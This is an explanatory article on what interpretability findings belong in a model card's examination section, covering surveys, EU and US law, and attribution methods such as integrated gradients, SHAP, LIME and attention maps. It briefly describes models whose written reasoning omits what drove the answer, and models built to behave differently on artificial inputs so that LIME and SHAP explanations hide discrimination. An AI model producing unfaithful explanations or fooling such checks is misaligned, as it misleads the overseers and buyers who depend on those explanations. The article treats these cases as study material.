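# Model examination sections: which interpretability findings to report with a released model

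## What is a model examination section, and what counts as examining a model?

A model examination section is the part of a model card or system card where a developer reports interpretability work on a released model. Interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, how a trained model produces its outputs. The section contains findings about the finished model that come from explaining individual outputs or studying its internal workings. Most of the rest of the card covers other matters, such as the model's purpose, training data, and test scores.

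Suppose a sentiment classifier labels film reviews "positive" or "negative". In its training data, nearly every review of a film called *Harbour Lights* was positive and nearly every review of *Night Ferry* was negative, so the classifier now labels a new review mostly by the film title in it and gives little weight to the reviewer's opinion. The developer does not know this and is about to publish the classifier with a model card.

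### Model cards and system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed the model card, a record of one or two pages that a developer publishes alongside a trained model. They were responding to failures that had surfaced only after release. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Any documentation that came with such models gave buyers very little information.

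The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance might vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Its core is a set of test results split by group and by combinations of groups, such as age and gender. For the film classifier, this might mean separate accuracy figures for each genre. Mitchell and colleagues mention interpretability as an optional addition to the nine sections. Their examples are saliency maps, TCAV and path-integrated gradients, which measure how strongly parts of an input, or a concept that a person has chosen, affect an output.

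Model cards were expected to have a wide readership: engineers choosing a model, developers comparing their own model with others, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt the technology, and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use the card to seek redress. Hugging Face runs the Hub, a website where developers publish models for others to download. Its *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the work of writing a card among a developer, who writes the code and runs the training, a "sociotechnic", who understands how technology and society affect each other over time (a lawyer or an ethicist, for instance), and a project organiser, who understands the project as a whole.

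The term "system card" has been used less consistently. Hugging Face's survey of documentation formats, *THE LANDSCAPE OF ML DOCUMENTATION TOOLS*, cites Procope and colleagues (2022) for system cards. They used the term for a document about a whole system, which might combine several models with ordinary software. The survey's example is Meta's card for the ranking of the Instagram feed. AI companies have since used the name for a long report on one deployed model, centred on its capabilities and on safety tests. The developer's staff usually write it, sometimes with contributions from outside testers, and its readers include customers, safety researchers and officials. The distinction between model cards and system cards was already blurring in 2022, when Hugging Face's *Appendix* to its guide on model cards listed OpenAI's system card for the image generator DALL-E 2 under model cards for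 large language models.

### An optional heading with no instructions

Hugging Face's model card template has an optional section called "Model Examination", between Evaluation and Environmental Impact. Hugging Face describes it in one sentence as an "experimental section some developers are beginning to add", where they can put explainability or interpretability work. The raw version of the template gives no more detail. In *Update README.md*, the Hub user Jcarmody93 pasted a copy of it into a model's card, and the heading is followed only by a hidden comment, "Relevant interpretability work for the model goes here", and the default text "More Information Needed".

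Hugging Face gives more guidance for other optional headings. For the societal impact assessment, it suggests questions such as whether the model is safe for children. The examination heading has no sample questions or examples. Hugging Face also doesn't assign it to any of the three authors, although it makes the developer responsible for technical specifications and training procedure, and the sociotechnic for bias and risks. The owner of our film classifier would have to guess what belongs in the section and who should write it.

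The heading belongs to a template that Hugging Face revised in 2022. The *Model Card Guidebook*, by Ezi Ozoani, Marissa Gerchick and Margaret Mitchell, who had led the 2018 paper, announced the updated template, an annotated version, a tool for writing cards without programming, a user study and the survey of documentation formats. The tool, *Model_Cards_Writing_Tool*, has a separate page for Model Examination, again between evaluation and environmental impact. In about four years, interpretability moved from an optional extra in a research paper to a heading in a widely available form.

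It is less clear why Hugging Face added the section. Neither the Guidebook's overview nor the release notes for a later version of the company's software library, Hugging Face's *pypi huggingface-hub 0.12.0*, mention the heading, though the notes list several template changes and link the work to the Guidebook. Hugging Face does describe its general procedure for choosing headings. The team looked at the most downloaded language models that had cards, noted which sections recurred, and grouped them under common headings, using the card for BLOOM, a large open language model, as a guide. But a section that "some developers are beginning to add" can hardly have been among the most frequent. The likeliest explanation is that the team had seen a few examples and made room for more, but that is an inference from one sentence.

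Reader demand does not seem to have been the reason. For its *User Studies*, Hugging Face asked eight people, including two machine learning engineers, a lawyer and a policy manager, what they most needed to know about a model. They named the task or domain, the training data and procedure, how to run the model, its biases and limits, and its licence. Nobody asked how the model reached its outputs. Eight people are too few to settle what readers want, and people seldom ask for information they have never seen in a card. Still, Hugging Face's current documentation has the same priorities. Its general page, *Model Cards*, lists what a card should describe and does not include interpretability.

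### What there is to examine

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, arranged in layers. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed once training stops, so the film classifier applies the same weights to every review. Everything it learned about *Harbour Lights* is somewhere in those weights, but no one can find it by reading through them. In slides for a course on language processing, Stanford (2025) contrasts a 1986 network, small enough to study unit by unit, with current language models, which have billions of neurons. With current models, it says, researchers cannot "just stare at model weights" to understand a prediction.

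*Activations* are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. They differ from review to review, so they are more useful for asking what the network did with a particular review.

In interpretability research, a *feature* is a direction in the space of activations that appears to stand for a recognisable concept. In older machine learning writing, the word means an input variable, such as a patient's age. Suppose one layer produces only three numbers, and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) tracks mentions of the film *Harbour Lights*. To measure how strongly the feature is present, we multiply each activation by the matching entry of the direction and add the results. A review that names the film might give activations of (5, 2, 5), for a strength of 0.6 × 5 + 0 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. A review that names no film might give (1, 6, 0), for a strength of 0.6. Real layers have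 hundreds or thousands of numbers, and finding meaningful directions is harder than calculating a feature's strength.

A *snapshot* is a copy of the model saved during training. If the developer kept one from each day, a researcher could look for the day when the title began to outweigh the rest of the review.

Researchers produce two sorts of result from this material. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of why the model gave a particular output, usually in terms of the input. For example, the classifier labels the sentence "Harbour Lights is a dull two hours" as positive, and an explanation might attribute most of the positive score to the title and a small negative share to "dull". A *mechanistic finding* is a claim about what some internal part of the network represents or does. In this example, the claim could be that the direction above carries the title's influence on the label.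 Ideally, a researcher would test this by subtracting that direction from the activations and checking whether the label changes to negative.

Researchers obtain both after training, by working on a finished model or a saved snapshot. Models that are readable by construction don't need this extra work. Lecture slides from Bar-Ilan University note that people regard some models from before deep learning as interpretable in themselves. A classifier that only adds up one weight per word would be an example. Its developer could print the table of weights, and anyone who saw a large positive number beside "Harbour Lights" would spot the problem. Deep networks have no such table, so somebody has to examine them after training, and the examination heading is a place to report that work.

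### Where evaluation ends and examination begins

Hugging Face does not define what belongs under this heading, so any boundary is partly a matter of choice. According to slides from Bar-Ilan University, interpretability has no standard definition either, though most people agree that it is different from performance. That agreement is enough for a workable test. Work counts as an examination if it makes a claim about how this particular model produces its outputs and gives evidence for the claim, whereas a behavioural evaluation scores the outputs.

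The difference matters because two classifiers can have the same accuracy in testing but perform differently on new films. Suppose the developer tests the film classifier on 1,000 reviews, and in 900 of them the reviewer shares the general opinion of the film. A classifier that used only titles would label those 900 correctly and the other 100 wrongly, for an accuracy of 90%. A second classifier ignores titles and uses the wording of the review, but mistakes sarcasm for praise in one review out of ten. Its accuracy is also 90%, so the two cards would have identical evaluation sections. On reviews of a film that came out last week, the second classifier would do about as well as before, but the title-based classifier would have learned nothing about the new title.

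Explaining a few dozen outputs would probably reveal the problem, because film titles would keep appearing as the most influential words. Internal methods could also reveal it, but not automatically. In probing, for example, a researcher trains a simple classifier to read some property from the activations. Stanford's recipe for probing starts with a hypothesis about which concept matters, so a researcher who never thought of film titles would not probe for them.

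A well-designed evaluation can also expose a shortcut, and this is where the boundary between evaluating a model and examining it is hardest to draw. Slides for an earlier edition of the course (Stanford, 2023) describe a 2019 study by McCoy and colleagues, who tested four models for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. All four did well on the standard test. The researchers then ran them on HANS, a test set built around crude rules of thumb, such as assuming that a sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. Accuracy was high where the rule gave the right answer and very low where it failed.

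McCoy and colleagues looked only at outputs, but they learned a good deal about how the models reached their answers. The film developer could do the same by scoring the 100 dissenting reviews separately. The title-based classifier would get none of them right, and the rival would get about 90 right if its mistakes are evenly spread.

It seems better to classify a finding by the claim it makes than by whether the study looked inside the network. Limiting "examination" to studies that look inside would exclude many post-hoc explanations, which need only inputs and outputs, and Hugging Face's sentence mentions explainability as well as interpretability. The figure for the dissenting reviews is a score, so it belongs under Evaluation. Suppose the developer then takes 200 reviews, replaces only the film title in each, and finds that most labels change. The statement "this classifier labels reviews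 largely by film title" is now a claim about how the model produces its outputs, supported by an experiment, so it belongs under Model Examination even though nobody has looked at an activation.

### Borderline cases

**A benchmark score** counts as evaluation, no matter how high it is or how finely the developer breaks it down, because models that work in quite different ways can get the same score, as the film example showed.

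**An architecture diagram** depicts the inside of the model, but only the arrangement of its layers before training. The title-based classifier and its rival could have identical diagrams. Google's *Explore a model card*, a guide for readers, says only that architecture information can give insight into how developers built and trained a model. The template puts this information under a separate heading, Technical Specifications. A diagram can support an examination by showing where in the network a researcher found something, but by itself it doesn't show what the model learned.

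**A field headed "explainability" that holds only intended uses** also does not count as examining the model. Suppose the film developer writes there that the classifier is for cinema chains that want to sort customer comments. That is useful to know, which is why Mitchell and colleagues gave intended use its own section, but it would be equally true of a classifier that labelled reviews at random. A survey of examination sections therefore has to check their contents, because a count based on headings would include entries like this one.

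**A study of the base model, cited on a fine-tuned model's card,** is harder to classify. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on narrower data, and many models on the Hugging Face Hub are made from someone else's model in this or a similar way. Hugging Face's base-model metadata distinguishes fine-tunes, adapters (small sets of added weights), quantised copies (the same weights, stored less precisely) and merges of several models. Suppose the film classifier is a fine-tune of a general language model in which researchers once found a feature for film titles. They studied different weights, so their findings can't show whether the feature is now decisive for the classifier's label or has no influence on it.

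A finding about a related model is worth citing, provided the developer makes clear which model the researchers studied. It counts as an examination of the released model once someone repeats the main check on the released weights. The risk of skipping that step depends on how the two models are related. A finding will often carry over to a quantised copy, which differs from its original only by rounding. A merge of two models is not close enough to either one to assume the same, and neither is a released model to an early snapshot from its own training.

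**A reading of the model's written reasoning** is the hardest of these cases. Suppose that instead of the small classifier, the developer releases a language model that writes a few sentences before giving its label, such as "The reviewer complains about the slow pacing, so the review is negative." That text is an output, so if the developer counts how often it mentions pacing or grades how sensible it sounds, the result is a behavioural evaluation.

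The developer may want to go further and cite the reasoning as evidence that the model judges reviews by what they say about pacing. This is the right kind of claim, and the reasoning is some evidence for it. The model produces its label after the reasoning and with the reasoning as part of its input, so the reasoning may well have influenced the label, whereas an explanation requested afterwards could not have. But the model can also choose a label from the title alone and still produce plausible remarks about pacing. Reading more of the reasoning will not establish its *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output.

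The developer can partly answer this by swapping *Night Ferry* for *Harbour Lights* in the review, changing nothing else, and running the model again. If the label turns positive and the reasoning still does not mention the title, the reasoning has left out something that affected the result. If the label stays the same across many such swaps, titles are probably not driving it, and the stated reasons have passed one test. A card that reports the reasoning together with a check like this contains an examination, whereas the reasoning alone is only a sample of the model's output.

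## How often are interpretability findings published with a model, and does any rule require them?

Most model cards contain no interpretability findings. In the most direct count, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found nothing on the subject in more than 80 of 100 cards on Hugging Face. No law in the EU, California or New York requires developers to publish such findings. But from December 2027, the EU will require makers of some high-risk AI systems to help their customers interpret outputs.

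### What the surveys counted

Mamirov and colleagues sorted the contents of the 100 cards into 11 categories and graded each category as detailed, mentioned only, or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered architecture, evaluation metrics and compute requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias and fairness, though often superficially. Interpretability appeared in roughly 20%.

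If the 100 cards were a random sample, the true share would probably be between about 13% and 29%. But the team seems to have chosen them for variety, since it describes them as spanning diverse model types, sizes and deployment contexts. An older, much larger survey gives some reason to think that the cards are also better than average.

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a card, though those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect seven kinds of section: training, evaluation, uses, limitations, environmental impact, citation and how to start. They did not count interpretability sections, so their survey gives no earlier figure to compare with the 20%. Their keywords matched about 90% of sections to a category,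 so any interpretability section must have been left uncategorized or placed under another label. Hugging Face revised its template in 2022, so few developers could have used the examination heading by that October.

The earlier survey still helps in judging whether the Atlas sample is typical. Liang and colleagues found an evaluation section in 15.4% of all cards and in 47% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, while over 90% of cards in the Atlas sample had evaluation metrics. Practice may have improved in three years, and the two teams may have applied different standards, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the Atlas cards were unusually thorough. If so, the share of all cards on the Hub with interpretability content is probably well below 20%.

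A count of cards might also miss findings that exist. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names across the cards, including 97 for usage information alone, so a developer could easily have put an interpretability result under "Limitations" or "Notes". Findings may also be in a linked paper. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) read 132 model documents by hand for *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* and found that 45 linked to an academic paper without summarising its key information. A customer who reads only the card learns nothing from such a paper, but that doesn't mean nobody has studied the model.

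Developers of popular models mostly write what another programmer needs to run the model and cite it. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face, using data from 28 February 2026. The median card in the popular group had 451 words when the team ranked models by downloads and 483 when they ranked by likes, against roughly 230 to 240 for unpopular models. Popular cards also had more code examples and more links to code and papers. Of the 18 popular cards the team read closely, 17 had a code block, 16 had a paper reference, and 12 mentioned intended use, limitations or risks. The team also measured 31 features of each repository, none of which concerned interpretability.

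Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tested whether a language model could write model cards. They looked for long, original English cards among those of the 1,000 most popular models. Only 231 of the 926 English cards had 1,000 words of description, and further filtering left 48. Their system wrote a card for each of these 48 models from its files and any associated paper. A little over half of the generated cards were entirely correct, and the paper had the greatest effect on quality. The template was Mitchell and colleagues' nine-section card with two additions, "How to Use" and "Memory and Hardware Requirements", so it had no section for interpretability work. Adding one would not have helped much where nobody had done the work, because a generator can only summarise findings that are already in its sources.

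We cannot tell whether reporting is becoming more common. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the standardised data needed to track explainability over time do not exist.

### Why so few cards have them

Researchers have offered several explanations for thin documentation in general, but none of their surveys asked developers why they had left out interpretability findings. The evidence is therefore indirect, and some of the explanations have very little support.

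**Cost** is the best-supported explanation. Mamirov and colleagues argue that good documentation takes dedicated staff, which is plausible, but they don't measure it. Liang and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a different optional section, environmental impact. Only 639 of their 32,111 model cards had anything in that section, and in 542 of those the text matched a template that the model-building tools AutoNLP and AutoTrain insert automatically. A person apparently wrote the section in the other 97 cards, or 0.3% of the total. It seems that few developers will make an extra measurement for a card, but they will publish one that their software has already made.

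Writing up a finding is only a small part of the work. In the same study, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 models in about 40 minutes each. The developer of our film classifier could summarise the title-swapping experiment much faster, but only after designing it, running it and checking the results. Studying the internals of a large language model takes even more work. Neither survey estimated how much work goes into producing the findings.

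**Missing expertise** is a more speculative explanation for why model cards omit interpretability findings. Hugging Face's guide lists three authors for a card, none of them an interpretability researcher. Bhat and colleagues found that companies' cards ranked first on 11 of their 22 questions, while cards on Hugging Face did worse on most questions than those from companies and GitHub. Companies have more specialists, which fits this explanation, but they also have more money, lawyers and business customers, which could also explain the difference.

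Secrecy does little to explain why developers don't publish findings about models with downloadable weights. Anyone can study those weights, so withholding findings only hides embarrassing results. The argument is stronger for models offered as a service. Mamirov and colleagues point out that detailed disclosure can reveal training methods, data sources and architectural choices to competitors, but they have no data on how often this concern stops developers from publishing.

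Companies may also worry about legal liability. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. Twelve had published tests of what their models can do, but only four had evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. The team suggests that capability scores help sell a model, whereas admitting a risk could help someone sue. Interpretability findings can have either effect. The film developer would readily report that the classifier responds to words of praise, but might not mention that it relies on titles. If liability influences what companies publish, published findings should be more flattering than unpublished ones, but outsiders can't check this from the cards.

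The examination heading's lack of instructions is a gap, but adding them would probably change little on its own. Hugging Face supplied training materials for the rest of the card, and Bhat and colleagues found that the vast majority of its users had not followed them. Of the 50 Hugging Face cards in their sample, only one discussed ethics or bias. Prompting developers while they build the model looks more promising. The same team made a tool that shows the card's empty sections beside the programmer's code. In a small study with 16 participants, people who had the tool thought more deliberately about ethical questions, but the card's sections did not include interpretability.

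Few readers ask how a model reached its outputs, and none of the eight people in Hugging Face's user study wanted to know. Some evidence suggests that companies disclose more when customers want the information. Wan and colleagues found that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that served both businesses and consumers. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sold mainly to businesses. The team's explanation is that a company building on someone else's model takes on some of its risks, and so wants to know more about it.

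It is uncertain whether a better model card increases downloads on the Hub. After Liang and colleagues added cards to the 42 models, downloads rose by 29% in one batch of 16, with no significant change in a control group. In the other batch, of 26, downloads rose by about 2%, as they did in the control group. The new cards covered ordinary subjects such as training and use. A developer considering a month of interpretability work has no comparable figure to suggest that readers would be interested in the findings.

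### What the laws require

The relevant laws differ in whom they cover and who gets to read the result. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as large language models. A voluntary EU code explains the duties for general-purpose models in more detail. The California and New York laws cover only developers of the most powerful models.

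| Rule | Are interpretability findings required? | Who receives the document | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 and Annex IV | Help with interpreting outputs is required; findings about internals are unmentioned | The customer (Article 13); authorities (Annex IV) | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Unmentioned | The EU's AI Office, on request | Since 2 August 2025 |
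| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Unmentioned in the documentation form; possible evidence in the model report | Mainly the AI Office | Since August 2025, for companies that sign |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Unmentioned | The public | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Unmentioned | The public and the state | From 1 January 2027 |

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring interpretability findings. It says a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the organisation using the system, such as an employer that has bought applicant-ranking software. The system's instructions must describe, "where applicable", its technical capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output".

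This requires the seller to describe what the system can do to explain its output. If the software shows a recruiter which parts of an application raised the score, the instructions would have to cover that display. But the article doesn't require the seller to study how the model ranks people and report the findings. Because of the words "where applicable", a seller could also argue that a system without explanation features has nothing to describe, although the system would still have to meet the general transparency standard.

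Annex IV lists what the seller must document for the authorities, including the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, what the system is designed to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". For a classifier that adds up one weight per word, a table of the weights would satisfy the last requirement. It is hard to say what would satisfy it for a neural network with billions of weights. Read literally, it would require knowledge that nobody has, so a regulator will probably accept a description of the main design choices. The annex also requires an assessment of the technical measures that deployers need to interpret outputs. A developer could reasonably include interpretability results in this documentation, but the public would not see them.

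An amending law has postponed these duties, as *The National Law Review* reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already subject to EU safety law, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

**General-purpose models in the EU.** For models such as large language models, Annex XI requires technical documentation of the architecture, number of parameters, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. It repeats the phrase about the relevance of parameters but adds "as applicable". For models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the documentation must also include evaluation results and a description of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the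 model misbehave. Annex XI doesn't list interpretability. Developers must provide the documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU AI Act exempts free and open-source general-purpose models from its documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk, so the duty doesn't cover many models with downloadable weights. The exemption makes some sense because outsiders can examine the weights themselves, but EU law will therefore do little to fill the empty examination sections on Hugging Face.

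Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's Model Documentation Form turns Annex XI of the Act into a set of fields, none of which is for interpretability.

The model report, which applies only to models with systemic risk, leaves more room for interpretability findings. Signatories must carry out "state-of-the-art model evaluations" and send the AI Office a report on the risks they found and why they consider them acceptable. The code's examples of evaluation are mostly behavioural, such as question sets and red-teaming, and the report must include a few randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. But the code also provides for evaluators to have access to activations and gradients where appropriate. (A gradient measures how a small change in one of the network's numbers would alter the result.)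 A developer could therefore use a study of the model's internals to argue that the model was not hiding a dangerous ability, so the code arguably invites such studies indirectly. Signatories need to publish only a summary of the report, and only if this would help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

So far, signing the code has been at most modestly associated with openness. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies.

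California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report giving its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their "assessments of catastrophic risks", the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may publish all this "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card", but the law does not require that document to include an examination section.

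A developer may still choose interpretability as one of its methods for assessing catastrophic risk, which under the Act includes a model evading its developer's control. The summary would then have to cover the results. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith, so a company could be breaking the law if it publishes an unfounded claim that internal tests show its model to be safe. This prohibition should encourage careful wording, but it may also give a cautious legal department another reason to leave the section out.

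New York's RAISE Act also applies to large developers of frontier models. It mainly requires them to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It does not require them to disclose interpretability findings. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law more closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

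### Technical standards and transparency scores

Standards bodies mention explainability more explicitly than legislators do, but they too focus on methods. SPDX is a standard machine-readable format for listing the components of a piece of software. Its *AI* profile, which extends the format to AI models and datasets, has a free-text field called *modelExplainability*. The official definition says the field "describes methods that can be used to explain the results from the AI model". The examples given are SHAP and LIME, two techniques for estimating how much each part of an input contributed to an output.

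The film developer could fill the field with "SHAP and LIME work on this model" without having run either of them. The same entry would be true of the rival classifier that ignores titles, so a buyer couldn't use it to tell the two apart. The field encourages developers to list tools, and those who want to report a result have to add it unprompted. SPDX could easily fix this by adding a second field for what the developer found and on which version of the model.

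Two other standards have a similar emphasis. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes explainability goals and methods for many groups, including developers, auditors and the people affected by a system's decisions, at every stage from design to retirement. TS 104 224, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, includes requirements for documenting a statement of the system's purpose under the heading "static explicability analysis". Such a statement is useful but, like a list of intended uses, does not explain how a model works.

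Scorecards have no legal force, but they could put pressure on developers because companies dislike coming last. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose latest edition is from December 2025. Its 100 indicators range from the water used in training to whistleblower protection, but none concerns interpretability findings. The closest, "deeper model properties", covers whether the company has described the architecture in detail. A study of the model's internals might earn credit as part of a risk evaluation, but a company can get every point without one.

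The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several others harder to satisfy, so the drop does not necessarily mean that companies became that much more secretive. Wan and colleagues did find some real declines in transparency, such as companies no longer disclosing facts they had published before. Interpretability reporting could have risen or fallen over the same period without affecting the score.

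The omission is stranger in the *AI Transparency Atlas*, which measured how rarely cards cover interpretability and noted that Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 included interpretability studies. Yet its proposed scorecard has no row for the subject. The text describes 23 subsections and the printed table lists 36, but interpretability is missing from both the table and the weights, which add up to 100% without it. Safety evaluation makes up 25% of the score, including 4 points for "deception behaviors", where an interpretability study might count as supporting evidence. The paper used language models to score 50 models for less than $3 in total, so adding a row for interpretability would have cost a few cents, and it would have given developers at least a small reason to fill in the section.

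## What do explanations of single outputs tell a reader about the model?

An explanation of a single output estimates how much each part of one input contributed to that output. Researchers have found faults in models this way. But the estimates depend on choices that a heat map doesn't show, and popular methods often disagree. A handful of examples is also weak evidence about what a model does in general.

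Most of these methods are forms of *feature attribution*, which scores each part of the input. "Feature" here has its older meaning of an input variable.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest method is *gradient saliency*. For an image classifier, a researcher computes a gradient for each pixel, which measures how much a tiny change to that pixel would affect the output, and highlights the pixels with the largest values in a heat map called a saliency map. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, so the researcher combines the gradients for those numbers into one score per word.

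Gradient saliency has no baseline. It compares the input only with nearly identical inputs, so it can miss an input's effect when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input, x. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for the output. Similarly, if the title *Harbour Lights* pushes our film classifier's score close to its maximum, a tiny change to the title's embedding barely changes the score, and the saliency map could leave the title unhighlighted.

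Their solution, *integrated gradients*, starts from a baseline input x′ that should contain no information, such as a black image. The researcher moves in small steps from x′ to the real input x and averages the gradients along the way. The score for input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real input). In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives x a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. In practice, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps brought the sum within 5% of that difference.

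The choice of baseline can hide a cue completely. If a pixel has the same value in the image and the baseline, the first bracket in the formula is zero, and so is the pixel's score. With a black baseline, a black pen mark on an X-ray always scores zero, however much the model relies on it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black baseline for images and an all-zero embedding for text. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average image. They cite an experiment in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one reversed the sign of most scores.

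### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on them . The players are the parts of the input and the payout is the model's output. We add the parts one at a time, note how much each addition changes the output, and average over every possible order:

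φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of parts, S is a set of parts that doesn't include i, and v(S) is the output when only the parts in S are present. The sum runs over every such set, and the factorials give the share of orderings of the parts in which exactly those in S come before i.

Suppose a film review has only two words, "Harbour" (the film's name) and "dull", and the classifier gives it a positive score of 0.8 out of 1. To score the review with a word missing, the developer has to choose something to put in its place. The table shows the scores for two replacements.

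| Words kept | Every missing word left blank | Missing "Harbour" left blank, missing "dull" replaced by "awful" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "Harbour" only | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| "dull" only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When blanks replace the missing words, adding "Harbour" first raises the score by 0.4 (from 0.5 to 0.9), and adding it after "dull" raises it by 0.6 (from 0.2 to 0.8). Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, 0.5. For "dull", the changes are −0.3 and −0.1, so its value is −0.2. The two values add up to 0.3, the total change from 0.5 to 0.8.

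With the second choice, "Harbour" gets 0.6 and "dull" gets +0.1. The classifier, the review and the formula are the same, but "dull" now counts in the film's favour because it is milder than "awful". Both results are correct. A reader who sees only "dull: +0.1" would probably conclude that the classifier misunderstands the word.

When parts of the input tend to occur together, the way the software fills gaps also matters. It can fill a gap with words drawn at random from other reviews, or only with words that fit the rest of the review. Under the second approach, if a review contains "marvellous" and the title is missing, the software will usually fill in *Harbour Lights*. "Marvellous" can then receive credit for implying the title, even if the classifier ignores the word itself. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two approaches are guaranteed to agree only when the parts are statistically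 independent, which words in a review are not.

Computing exact Shapley values takes four runs of the model for two words but more than a million for twenty, so software usually estimates them from a sample of those runs. Even when computed exactly and with the same baseline, Shapley values can differ from integrated gradients. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and both baselines are zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who were arguing for integrated gradients, conceded that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

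### LIME and attention maps

LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one around a single input. For a film review, LIME makes many copies with random words removed, runs the classifier on each, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a linear model with one coefficient per word, and those coefficients are the explanation.

LIME compares against the altered copies, so its answer depends on how the software alters them. If most copies keep the title, LIME gives little information about what happens without it. The copies may also look nothing like real reviews, which a dishonest developer could exploit. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a model can make discriminatory decisions on real data but not on artificial copies. LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, then produce explanations that don't reveal the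 discrimination.

An attention map shows a model's attention weights, often as lines or shading between words. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, these weights set how much information each word's position takes from other positions. The map needs no baseline because the model has already computed the weights. But information also travels by other routes, and later layers may not use what attention has gathered.

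Two 2019 papers disagreed over whether attention explains a model's outputs. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found across several language tasks that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based scores. They could also find very different attention weights that gave the same prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that the answer depends on the definition of explanation and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. They proposed four tests, one of which replaces the learned attention weights with equal weights to see whether the learned ones mattered. They found that alternative weights did exist but performed poorly on a simple diagnostic test, so the earlier result did not prove attention useless.

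Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied only tasks where attention agreed with other importance scores, and concluded from experiments with people that it still failed as an explanation. Sarpong and Commey consider the debate unsettled, but regard attention as at best a partial account of which inputs mattered. Their view seems right, because an attention map accurately describes one step in the computation, but a model card would need other evidence to claim that the step decided the output.

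### Does the heat map depend on the model?

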